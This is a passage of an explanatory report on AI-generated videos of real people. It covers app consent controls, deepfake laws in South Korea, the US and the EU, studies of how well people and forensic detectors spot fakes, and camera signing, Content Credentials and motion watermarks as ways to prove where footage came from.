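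Unlike a video, a double in a shared virtual space could respond to other people in real time while they believe they are dealing with the victim. That would be a serious form of impersonation, but for now the risk seems hypothetical.

### Consent controls in video apps

Before OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, the app made the best-known attempt to let people control their own likeness. Users uploaded a short video of their face, called a cameo, and chose whether only they, their friends or everyone could put them into generated scenes. They could also delete videos others made of them. Sora tried to block requests for public figures, and OpenAI said it had added safeguards against nudity and graphic violence in videos of real people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network*.

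Permission to use a person's face also covered scenes that person had never imagined. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, opened her cameo to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. An account named "JustineLover" soon posted a series of sexually suggestive clips of her. The account disappeared before she saw them, but she still had to keep checking for videos to delete. An app could instead ask people to approve each clip of themselves before anyone else sees it, though this would be less convenient.

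Other safeguards relied on users' honesty. New users ticked a box agreeing not to show people without their consent. Alice Marwick, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told the Times that most such guardrails are "more like a lazy traffic cop than a firm barrier".

Even strict controls only prevent abuse within the app that has them. Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the Evin clip, says one profile picture is now enough to replicate a person. If a well-designed app refuses a request, the user can upload the same picture to another service or use a model on their own computer.

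### What the new laws cover

South Korea's law goes furthest against the individual maker. It applies to anyone who edits another person's face, body or voice, against their will, into material that could arouse sexual desire or shame. In October 2024 the country removed the need to prove intent to distribute, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made possessing or viewing the material a crime. Because intent to distribute no longer had to be proved, the Seoul student was convicted even though he claimed to have shared nothing. That claim could only help to reduce his sentence.

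The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone online without consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. Since 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such material, within 48 hours of a verified request according to Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*.

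The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, had begun to apply on 2 December. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It may prevent some abuse, whereas the American removal duty begins only after someone has found the material and complained. The ban is probably easier to apply to an app that advertises undressing people than to a general video generator whose safeguards a user has bypassed.

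The table applies each measure to the kinds of video described above. The entries for the altered arrest footage are the least certain, because the people in it seem to have remained clothed.

| Synthetic video of a real adult | South Korea's sexual-crimes law | US Take It Down Act | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, never shared | Yes | No | Only the app that made it |
| Sexual, posted online | Yes | Yes | Only the app that made it |
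| Officer groping a clothed detainee | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Fake arrest without sexual content | No | No | No |
| Animated killing, sent as a threat | No | No | No |

The videos in the last two rows may still be illegal. Every US state has a law against written or electronic death threats, and Johnson's attacker went to prison although his video was not sexual. But Norwood reports that state courts have treated AI-generated threats inconsistently, partly because it is hard to prove the maker's intent and decide who is liable. Someone shown in a fake arrest might sue for defamation, as Shauni Kerkhoff did over the false gait match, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the victim must be able to identify the defendant.

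Illinois has filled part of the gap for schools. Banerji (2026), in *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*, reports that the state told schools to treat AI deepfakes as cyberbullying in their policies by 1 July 2026. The new definition refers to AI-generated digital replicas, according to the Daily Herald's *Suburban schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect*. The definition could therefore cover a video of a classmate in a humiliating dance or fight, which the three laws in the table would not cover. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, says a policy should tell victims whom to contact as well as threaten offenders with punishment.

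### The free-expression objections

A law against every unwanted animation of a real person would prohibit much political satire. In autumn 2025 President Trump posted a fake video of the Democratic politician Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero, and an account belonging to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted fake videos of Vice President JD Vance. Both men presumably objected. Politicians with the power to remove such videos could also use it to remove fair criticism.

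This is a good reason to keep laws on non-sexual video narrow, but it does not justify having none. Lawmakers can restrict threats, or false depictions of crimes that viewers would believe, and leave obvious mockery alone. The fake clip of Pokelawls being arrested shows how hard it would be to draw that line, since it was apparently a joke and many people still believed it.

The 48-hour deadline gives platforms a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they risk a penalty for leaving a clip up and little for taking it down. Someone could exploit this to suppress lawful material. For example, a hasty moderator might delete a whole video in which a fake sexual clip precedes a genuine recording of an arrest. Supporters of the deadline can answer that the law covers only intimate material, and that a platform can restore a clip it removed by mistake, whereas a sexual fake is hard to recall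 once it has spread. That answer seems strong for sexual material but would be much weaker for a fake arrest, because deciding whether an arrest happened can take more than two days.

South Korea's law also covers private conduct, and that limit on expression is harder to defend than a ban on publishing. One objection is that the state should not punish someone for a picture that nobody else has seen. Wang Shuwen, a Beijing lawyer who works on digital violence, replies in 郝's report that making the image already violates the victim's dignity. A private collection can also leak, and by then the law cannot prevent the humiliation.

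The case for punishing viewers is weaker, at least for people who open a file without knowing what is in it. Nearly 62% of the suspects in the South Korean police figures were teenagers, so a broad criminal law will disproportionately affect children who may not understand it. The police made 1,438 arrests for deepfake-related offences in that period but formally detained only 72 people. They are also preparing prevention lessons with the education ministry.

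## Can forensic tools detect synthetic motion?

Software that reliably separates generated clips from real ones would help a platform with 48 hours to take down a sexual fake, or a court with a disputed recording. Several research detectors are right more than 95% of the time in their developers' own tests. But their accuracy drops, sometimes almost to the level of random guessing, when a clip comes from an unfamiliar generator or has been shrunk or compressed.

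### How well people do by eye

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is close to the 60% in the smaller study by Sarfraz and colleagues.

On average, people predicted their own scores almost exactly but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with others. Those who were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified were more likely to judge clips real and to say they would share them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident, so self-rated literacy is a poor guide to who can spot a fake.

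In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of one person speaking. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. The hardest fakes to identify were those that the model LTX 2.3 had animated from a still frame. The volunteers labelled 25.2% of these as fake, but they also labelled 24.0% of the real clips as fake, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

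Sarfraz and colleagues had found the opposite with an earlier model from the same company. Its animated stills were the easiest fakes to spot. The two studies had different subjects and viewers, but advice about what to look for probably goes out of date quickly.

*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching 80 videos and found no difference between real and generated ones. It therefore offers no evidence that viewers sense something odd in generated videos even when they cannot name it.

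People might do better with a full-length walk or a struggle, because human vision is very sensitive to how bodies move. These studies used everyday scenes or people talking, so they don't rule this out.

### A detector for human actions

In *Human Action CLIPs* (2024), Bohacek and Farid set out to detect generated videos of people in motion. They first planned to reconstruct the body in 3D and look for implausible movement, but they could not do this reliably when poses varied and objects hid parts of the body, so they chose a method that judges still frames. Farid is the forensics expert who later examined the Evin clip.

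The researchers generated 3,100 clips with seven text-to-video models, including Runway's Gen-3 and an early version of Google's Veo. The clips show 100 everyday actions, such as jogging, folding laundry and walking up stairs, and last between 2 and 11 seconds. For comparison, they took 100 real videos of the same actions from Pexels, a stock-footage site. Without this matching, a detector might have learned only that certain actions are usually fake.

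The method uses CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned pictures to turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP converts each frame into 512 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label the frame real or fake. If most frames are labelled fake, the method labels the video fake. It ignores the order of the frames, so it would give the same result for a clip played backwards and detects fake videos of human motion without measuring the motion.

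The best version, which the researchers had also trained on labelled frames, classified 99.2% of videos correctly. It correctly identified 99.9% of the fakes and 98.5% of the real videos. The 98.5% figure is rough because each round of testing included only about 20 real videos.

The researchers then tested a basic version, which used CLIP without that extra training, on degraded videos. They had reduced either the picture size or the bit rate, the amount of data used for each second of video.

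| Share of the original kept | Accuracy with a smaller picture | Accuracy with a lower bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 75% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 25% | 72.8% | 95.1% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 92.3% |

Heavy compression reduced the detector's accuracy only slightly, but shrinking the frames eventually reduced it to chance. The frames averaged 892 by 355 pixels at half size, so they were about 446 by 178 at quarter size. This could be a problem for security footage, where the person of interest may fill only a small part of the frame.

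To simulate a new generator, Bohacek and Farid trained the basic version on six of the models and tested it on the seventh. Accuracy averaged 95.2% and never fell below 91.9%. This is impressive, but all seven models date from the same period and the real videos all came from one site.

The basic version did far worse on real webcam footage of people talking. In a test that included both genuine recordings and ones manipulated by face-swapping or lip-syncing, it labelled 93.1% of the fakes correctly but also labelled 84.8% of the genuine recordings as fake. It had learned what real video looks like from stock footage, which is usually sharp and well lit. Bodycam or night-time security footage might cause the same errors.

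The basic version also detected only 39.1% of computer-graphics clips from a dataset made with the game *Grand Theft Auto*. The video that threatened Judge Jennifer Johnson imitated that game. A 3D double animated with recorded movement may also look more like game graphics than text-to-video output.

The same detector caught 97.1% of 100 generated clips with no people in them. Bohacek and Farid conclude that it had learned to recognize generated content in general, not human motion specifically. They consider this an advantage, since the method should work on more kinds of video. But the test included no real clips, so a detector that labelled almost everything fake would also have scored well.

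### Models of one person's gestures

Two years earlier, the same researchers had built a detector that did measure movement, but only that of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) describes a model of how he normally moves when he speaks. They built it in response to a fake video from March 2022 that appeared to show him surrendering to Russia.

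Researchers collected 506 minutes of genuine video of Zelenskyy from public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and armchair conversations. Software took 20 measurements of his face and head and 12 of his shoulders, elbows and wrists. For each 10-second clip, the researchers calculated how closely each of the 496 possible pairs of measurements changed together. Zelenskyy's nods, for example, tended to go with particular arm movements. The classifier learned these patterns only from genuine clips and flagged any clip that did not fit them.

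| Measurements used | Genuine clips accepted | Surrender fake detected | Lip-sync fakes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 94.7% | 83.9% | 17.4% |
| Arms and shoulders | 95.0% | 33.3% | 12.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 100% | 94.9% |

The best general detector from a large public competition caught 1.7% of the clips from the surrender video. However, the researchers had only four fakes of Zelenskyy, about three minutes in total. They also cut the genuine footage into overlapping clips, then divided the clips at random into training and test sets. Some of the genuine test clips therefore probably shared five seconds of footage with a training clip, which would make them easier to accept as genuine.

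Such a model needs hours of footage to learn how much each relationship normally varies. People gesture differently at a lectern and in an armchair, and one speech shows only one setting. The model also needs many relationships. With ten chosen at random, it identified a median of 8.4% of the fakes and other world leaders in the test, but with 400 it identified 99.5%.

The method suits people with hours of video online, such as presidents and perhaps streamers. It would be of little use to a schoolgirl whose classmate has animated a photograph of her. It also needs a clear view of the speaker's face and arms, which security cameras rarely provide.

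### Body mechanics and joint movement

The 3D reconstruction that Bohacek and Farid gave up on has since become practical, at least in easy conditions. *HumanScore* fits a skeleton and a body surface to each video and scores it for extra limbs, bones that change length, joints that bend too far, body parts that pass through each other, impossible speeds and jerky movement. The prompts asked for one fully visible person in front of a fixed camera.

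Real internet videos of the same activities averaged 96.2 out of 100, while the averages for 13 generators ranged from 74.8 to 92.6. The gap between the real videos and the best generator was widest for joint angles, at 99.9 versus 86.8. Because these scores are averages over many clips, they do not measure how often the method would classify a single clip correctly.

Measurement error could also be a serious problem. Real movements recorded in a motion-capture laboratory scored 99.8, more than three points higher than real movements that software estimated from ordinary video. The best generator scored below the real videos by about the same margin. The laboratory recordings showed different movements, which may explain some of the gap between the two sets of real movements, but an investigator could easily mistake an estimation error for a sign of forgery.

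Obvious faults are now uncommon. *PhyMotion* (2026) reports that an AI model found severe anatomical distortions in only 2.7% of 3,000 randomly chosen generated videos. Looking only for such distortions would therefore miss nearly all fakes.

*PhyMotion* also describes a score for human movement, which had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 50 badly distorted clips and 50 clean ones. In fake detection, AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Here it is the chance that the score ranks a distorted clip as more suspicious than a clean one, and guessing would give 0.5. All 100 clips were generated, so the result shows that the score can find bad fakes, which is much easier than telling fakes from real footage.

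### Physical consistency

Other detectors look for people or objects moving in ways that break physical rules. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) mentions one that measures departures from Newtonian mechanics. He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, track many small points through a video and record how sharply each path bends, how quickly it changes direction and how abruptly its acceleration changes. A generated football kick can look smooth from one frame to the next even when the player's balance, the swing of the leg and the flight of the ball don't fit together as they would in a real kick.

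MotionPhys, a detector that measures physical consistency, correctly classified 84.2% of real clips and 72.8% of fakes in the GenBuster++ benchmark after training on a related collection. He, Tan and colleagues also trained it on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on clips from many. Its average AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for X3D, a general-purpose video classifier from 2020. Measuring physical consistency gave almost no advantage in accuracy, but it makes a verdict easier to explain.

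### Frame-to-frame regularities

Cameras and video generators leave different patterns in how pixels change over time. DeCoF, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between frames, had an average AUC of 0.826 in that second test. Its AUC ranged from 0.999 on the generator it was trained on to 0.452 on one it was not.

PwTF-DVD, which analyses how individual pixels fluctuate, showed an even wider range when Shykula and colleagues ran it on their clips of people speaking. It scored 0.93 on text-to-video clips from Alibaba's Wan 2.2 but only 0.27 on clips from Veo 3.1. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually rated the Veo fakes as less suspicious than the real videos, which would have misled an investigator.

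### General learned detectors

Most detectors learn whatever separates the real and fake clips in their training data, rather than applying rules about bodies or physics. *TT-DF* (2025) introduced a dataset of animated human bodies for training and testing detectors, apparently the first of its kind. *HumanForge* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger one, with more than 18,000 fakes of people from 16 generators, five of them for motion transfer.

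OmniAID, the best detector in one study, averaged 99.8% accuracy on familiar generators and scored at least 99.9% on each motion transfer model. When the researchers trained it on one generator and tested it on the other 15, its accuracy averaged 62.8%.

Heavy compression reduced OmniAID's accuracy on familiar generators to 75.6%. ResNet, a much simpler network from 2016, scored 79.9% on both clean and compressed clips, which made it the weakest detector on the clean clips but one of the better ones on the compressed clips. Xu and colleagues infer that the most accurate detectors depend on fine pixel patterns that compression destroys. Bohacek and Farid's method, however, kept most of its accuracy at a low bit rate. An investigator therefore cannot assume that because one detector withstands compression, another will too.

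Detectors also do worse when only part of the picture is fake. *A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (Shanu, 2026) describes a statistical test of how brightness changes across an image. The test's AUC was 0.99 on two collections of fully generated video but 0.72 and 0.62 on two that consisted largely of face swaps. Shanu suggests that the signal grows with the number of generated pixels. Altered arrest footage like that on TikTok, where much of the scene is genuine, could be difficult for such a method to detect.

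### Why results on familiar generators look too good

The table compares results on material similar to a detector's training data with results on less familiar material. The accuracy and AUC figures cannot be compared with each other.

| Detector | Familiar material | Less familiar material | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohacek and Farid, basic version | 96.9% | 95.2%, one generator left out | Accuracy |
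| OmniAID | 99.8% | 62.8%, trained on one generator | Accuracy |
| MotionPhys | 0.999, Open-Sora | 0.602, Wan 2.1, its worst result | AUC |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923, face fakes | 0.631, speaking clips | AUC |

Every generator leaves its own traces, and a detector can get a near-perfect score by learning those traces rather than anything that all fakes share. It may also learn quirks of the dataset. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of a large image benchmark whose results partly reflected differences in compression and resolution between the real and fake files. A detector that relies on such differences will fail when a real and a fake clip have both been through the same messaging app.

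According to *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026), detectors also become much less accurate on modern video when they are trained on existing collections, which consist mostly of short, low-resolution clips from earlier models.

However, the worst results may understate how well detectors can perform. Unlike the detector in the 62.8% test, a commercial detector would be trained on output from many generators. All nine detectors Shykula and colleagues tested were trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) excludes such detectors from its comparison because they are unsuited to fully generated video.

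Shykula and colleagues also tested newer training data by retraining their best detector on clips from one open model, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on xAI's Grok Imagine, although it had trained on neither. On Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a different open model, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUC across all generators. An update can therefore make a detector much better against some new fakes and worse against others, and a user would need a separate test to find out which.

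### Commercial tools and chatbots

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) avoids the problem of artificial test data by using fakes that people had encountered. Its 45 hours of video came from social media and from users of a detection platform. The AUC of leading open-source video detectors fell by half compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, which presents a rival system, reports that none of them reached 90% accuracy. Commercial detectors may have improved in the two years since then, but generators have also changed.

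The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* found that few of the tools it examined could analyse video, and that those that could had mixed results. It suggests that some tools did poorly on certain images because their makers had trained them mainly on faces, for security and fraud checks. Such a tool could be useful to a bank but unsuitable for detecting a fake video of a police chase.

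Many people will probably ask a chatbot instead of using a forensic tool. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three leading chatbots on Sora videos for NewsGuard. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts. If a chatbot says that most fakes look genuine, its assurance about any particular clip is nearly worthless.

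### What a score can tell an investigator

A detector's score of "98% fake", like the 94% gait match in the Capitol case, is not necessarily a probability, and it means little without the tool's error rates.

If an investigator ran MotionPhys on 1,000 real clips and 1,000 fakes, and it performed as it did on GenBuster++, it would flag 728 fakes and 158 real clips, so 82% of the flagged clips would be fake. It would pass 842 real clips and 272 fakes, so 24% of the passed clips would be fake. A flag is therefore useful evidence, but not enough on its own to justify a conviction or publication. It would be much weaker evidence if only a few of the clips were fake, because of the same base-rate problem that affects gait matches.

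Error rates measured on clear, well-lit video may not apply to footage of a dark corridor. A laboratory asked about bodycam footage could run its detector on genuine recordings from the same model of camera, saved in the same way, and count the false alarms. Such a test would have exposed the webcam problem in Bohacek and Farid's detector. Police forces have plenty of genuine footage to use, but matching fakes would be harder to obtain.

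Running a second detector helps less than it seems to if both were trained on the same datasets, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human judgment may be a better complement, since the LTX clips that the volunteers could hardly tell from real ones were among the easier fakes for some of the detectors.

A score for a whole file also does not show which part is fake, as with the compilation of Iranian bases. *HumanSAM* (2025) describes a more informative detector, which sorts fakes of people by whether the fault is in space, appearance or motion. An investigator can then look for that fault and may find an innocent explanation.

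Even a correct detection result may not settle whether a video is genuine. Bohacek and Farid expect videos that are partly generated or merely adjusted with AI to make it harder to classify footage as real or fake. For example, a detector might correctly find AI processing in a genuine recording that someone had only sharpened with AI.

### Will motion cues last?

Pixel traces are fragile, and developers have strong reasons to improve how their videos look. Movement might be a more lasting cue. In *HumanScore*, measures of speed and smoothness correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.35) with standard scores for visual quality, which suggests that visual quality can improve without the movement becoming more realistic. Movement should survive compression as long as software can still find the joints. An expert can also show a jury an elbow that bends the wrong way, which is easier for jurors to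 understand than a list of 512 numbers.

But better generators are already removing some of these cues. The generator Ray 3.0 scored 98.6 for smoothness in *HumanScore*, the same as real video. *Prompt-to-Gesture* (2026) found that generated hand gestures had speeds, accelerations and changes of acceleration similar to those of real ones. *PhyMotion* was designed as a training signal for video generators, so developers can use its score to train their models to avoid the errors it detects.

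Similarly, MotionPhys had an AUC of about 0.99 on clips from four generators released in 2023, but 0.60 on Wan 2.1, released in 2025. Results for generators released between those years were mixed, and other detectors also did poorly on Wan 2.1, so this is not a clear trend. MotionPhys still worked after He, Tan and colleagues removed or replaced half of its tracked points, but blurred or badly compressed video would be a much harder test.

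Cues based on how a particular person moves may remain useful for longer than cues based on human movement in general. Generators learn from enormous amounts of video, and the range of plausible human movement is the same for everyone. But a generator can learn how people walk and gesture without learning how Zelenskyy does, and the animation models in the gait tests mostly failed to reproduce an individual's walk. Person-specific cues would still protect only people with hours of genuine footage, and only until generators can learn from the same footage.

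## Signed cameras, Content Credentials and watermarks for video and 3D motion

A forensic detector infers a clip's origin from its pixels, but a camera or generator can attach evidence of origin when it creates the file, for anyone to check later. Whether that evidence survives depends on which systems handle the file. Security footage may stay in one organisation's system until a trial, while a generated movement passes through animation software, a renderer and a social media site before anyone sees it.

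### How a camera signs its footage

A hash is a short code that software calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, and any change gives a completely different one. Because a forger could alter the footage and calculate a new hash, the camera signs the original hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves its protected hardware. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that public key to the camera.

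The camera maker Axis Communications started an open-source project for signing video in 2021, according to the company's *Signed video*. ONVIF, an industry group that helps security products from different companies work together, has since developed a shared method. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* describes the method as a release candidate, with the final version expected at the end of 2026.

Security video consists of groups of frames. Each group starts with a full picture, and the other frames mostly record what has changed. Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes each frame and combines the result with the hash of the group's first frame. It then hashes the full list of these results, adds a code from the previous group to establish the order of the groups, and signs the result. The camera embeds the signature in the video as data that ordinary players ignore.

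Suppose that a group has four frames and someone edits the third. These codes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes that the camera signed | 7A | 31 | C4 | 58 | 9D |
| Codes recalculated after the edit | 7A | 31 | 0E | 58 | 42 |

The group's code no longer matches, and the frame codes show where the change is. Anyone can calculate 42, but the editor cannot sign it without the camera's private key. Editing frame 1 would have changed every code in the row, because the other frames' codes depend on frame 1.

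Verification software gives one of four results: authentic, authentic with missing pieces, not signed, or not authentic. The second result could help in a dispute like *United States v. Belt*, over gaps in a home camera's footage, by confirming that footage was missing, though it wouldn't show why.

### Exporting and editing a signed recording

Signing is off by default on Axis cameras. Even when it is on, a genuine video will come out unsigned if the recording or export software drops the signature data. The camera signs each group of frames only after recording it, so the end of a clip can also lack a signature. It is sensible to export some footage from after the event as well.

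An investigator can copy part of a signed recording without breaking the signatures, as long as the video data stays the same and the copy includes the data needed to check them. Brightening a dark picture, enlarging a face or compressing the file for email creates new video data that the camera did not sign. A police force that blurs a bystander's face before releasing footage should therefore keep the original, so that a court can compare the two versions.

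ONVIF's method does not yet cover sound, so a valid result for the picture is no evidence that the soundtrack is genuine. This matters most for bodycam footage, where a case may depend on whether an officer shouted a warning.

### Police body cameras

Axis Communications also offers signing on its body cameras. Its manual, *Axis body worn solution*, says that signing must be on during recording and that the system receiving the footage must support it. Users can't turn signing on afterwards for a video that has become controversial.

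Cameras can also protect footage by restricting access and keeping logs. Axon introduced security upgrades against deepfakes with its Body 3 camera, which by default requires a password or similar check to play, download or edit footage, according to The Star's *Axon boosts encryption, weighs blockchain to tackle body-cam ‘deepfakes’* (2019). The camera also keeps a log. One log, in an exhibit published by New York Courts, lists button presses, the battery level, the camera's connection to its dock and the start of a video upload. According to a note in the exhibit, a defence lawyer could use the log to challenge an officer's account of when they tried to start or stop recording.

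A fake made by an outsider, like the "Patrol 24 Hours" clips, would have no matching log entry or original file. If someone accuses the police force itself of fabrication, a signature from the camera is better evidence than the log, because an officer with access to the files would not have the camera's private key.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key, but not that the scene was real. If the actors in the Miami traffic stop had used a signing camera, the video would have had a valid signature.

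A signing camera will also sign a recording of a screen. The disputed video of the bombing in Tajrish was a recording of a CCTV screen, and a signature from the phone that filmed it would not have shown whether the CCTV footage was authentic. C2PA (2026), the specification for Content Credentials, includes an optional depth map, which records how far away each part of a scene was. A reviewer can flag a map that does not match the picture, as might happen with a photograph of a photograph, but most security cameras probably do not record depth.

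Anyone who put a screen in front of a fixed CCTV camera might appear in the footage from before and after, which is another reason to ask for the full recording.

### Content Credentials

ONVIF's signatures cover video streams from security cameras. Content Credentials are a more general system, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A credential is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which device or program made it, when, and how someone edited it. The list includes a hash of the content, so a checker can tell whether the credential belongs to that file.

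C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a program can label a file as wholly generated, altered by AI, or a mixture with at least one generated part. The program can also mark which seconds, or which area of the picture, AI changed. Such marks could distinguish the invented groping from the genuine arrest footage in the TikTok clips that joined them, but only if the editing tool wrote the record and the person posting the clip left it in place.

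The software can also list the material it used, including prompts and reference images, as "ingredients". A motion transfer program could record both the photograph of the person shown and the driving video. This would greatly help an investigator, although a victim might not want her photograph, or a link to it, attached to the fake.

The statements in a signed provenance record can be false even if the signature is valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a signature certifies only which key signed the record and that the record is unchanged. Checking for a watermark as well can reveal a conflict, such as an AI watermark in a file whose record describes it as a photograph.

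### Nikon's revoked certificates

The system depends on cameras signing only what they have captured. In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could put a valid signature on an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Software that verifies signatures stops trusting a revoked certificate only if it checks for revocation.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, Adobe's checking tool still described the signature on such an image as valid, while another tool called it invalid. Neither told the user that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA's rules make checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy, since an online check can reveal which certificates someone is looking up. The researchers argue that software should always check, and that downloading a list of revoked certificates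 would protect privacy better.

The Nikon case involved still photographs, so it is not evidence that anyone has forged signed CCTV footage. But a security camera that signs false data would create the same problem. Revocation can also cast doubt on genuine photographs from the same cameras.

Golaszewski and colleagues could also change the displayed date of a signed image, or the location recorded by a Google Pixel phone, without the checking tool detecting the change. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. ONVIF advises checking a certificate against the recording date instead of the current date, which avoids this problem but requires a trustworthy recording date.

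The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right if relying on them means treating a green tick as proof. A credential can still be useful alongside a witness, an original file and a known chain of custody. Google's phone and version 2.3 of the specification incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

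### From an animation file to a finished video

Suppose someone generates fight movements from a text description, applies them to a 3D double of a real person, renders the scene and posts the video. The record of where the movements came from can be lost at each step.

C2PA does not appear to have a standard way to embed credentials in BVH, FBX or glTF, which animators commonly use to store movement. Version 2.3 added support for file types including plain text, OGG audio and large AVI videos, according to C2PA. A separate method for ZIP-based files covers e-books, office documents and OpenXPS, according to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_zip*. The 3D format USDZ is not listed there, but it is also a ZIP archive, so a similar method might work for it.

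A 3D file can still have credentials in a separate "sidecar" file or an online store. But a sidecar is easy to leave behind when someone emails an animation or imports it into another program. Even if the sidecar is included, the program has to read it and list the movement as an ingredient of the finished video. C2PA also lets a program declare that an ingredient without credentials came from AI, but the program would need that information.

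| Step | Signed record | Watermark in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Export the movement | Needs a sidecar or online store | Present if the generator added one |
| Apply it to a character | Continues if the program lists the movement as an ingredient | Survived transfer to another skeleton in one test |
| Render a video | The renderer can sign a new record | Partly readable in one test, with a secret key |
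| Post the video | Many upload systems remove it | No published test on social media appears to exist |

Even a complete record might not warn viewers that a video is fabricated. An animator could use motion capture and a hand-built character, with no AI-generated material, to show an event that never happened. A "no AI used" label might have been accurate for the game-style video that threatened Judge Jennifer Johnson.

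### Watermarks in motion data

A watermark in the movement itself is more likely to survive these steps, because it does not depend on a separate record. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2000, mainly to protect copyright. *Robust Motion Watermarking based on Multiresolution Analysis* describes an early method that needed the original movement for comparison. *Robust watermarking motion data with DL-STDM* (2008) reports a method that resists noise, smoothing, cropping and timing changes better than earlier ones.

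Che, Carr and colleagues (2026) describe in *MoSign* what they call the first watermark added to skeletal movement while software generates it. They designed it to let anonymous virtual reality users prove their identity to someone they trust. The mark is a hidden code of 63 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A reader without the right key would get about half right by chance. In the test below, the system accepted a clip if at least 47 bits matched, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts.

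| Change to the movement | Bits read correctly | Clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| Transfer to another skeleton | 97% | 100% |
| Some joints missing | 89% | 96% |
| Only a short segment kept | 87% | 78% |

The researchers then rendered marked movements as video and estimated the joint positions from the picture. With the key, a purpose-built reader recovered 81% of the bits, or about 51 of the 63, but without it the reader did no better than chance. That average is above the threshold of 47, though some clips presumably fell below it. The figures come from clean renders of a textured body. Che and colleagues leave clothing textures, heavier obstructions and ordinary video for future work.

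This is an impressive result for a signal that has to pass from joints to pixels and back, but the public can't check for the mark themselves. Anyone who has the key can also create the mark, so a company could not safely publish the key. It would have to run its own checking service, and people would have to trust the answers. Platforms would also need a shared standard, because they can't test every clip with hundreds of secret keys.

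The watermark made the software's movement about 11% jerkier, but Che and colleagues did not test whether viewers could see the difference. In live use, the system showed nothing for almost ten seconds, though a shorter version cut this to two seconds with little loss of accuracy.

Watermarking the character rather than its movement is not obviously easier. In *Towards Secure and Usable 3D Assets* (2024), cropping a 3D model or rebuilding its surface made an older invisible watermark useless, with fewer than half the bits correct. If a 3D file has no watermark or credentials, investigators may be able to look for traces of the program that made it, an approach that *Who Generated This 3D Asset?* (2026) explores. Like other forms of forensic detection, this may have trouble with unfamiliar generators.

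### Watermarks in generated video

Google's SynthID puts a hidden signal into the pictures and sound that Google's models produce. Unlike a credential, the signal is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a website strips a file's metadata, as it did in the fake Orlando airport clip.

A positive result is strong evidence that an AI tool that uses SynthID generated or edited at least part of the file. It does not identify the person who made the clip or show that they meant to deceive anyone. A genuine photograph can contain the watermark if its owner used Google's AI to remove a stranger from the background.

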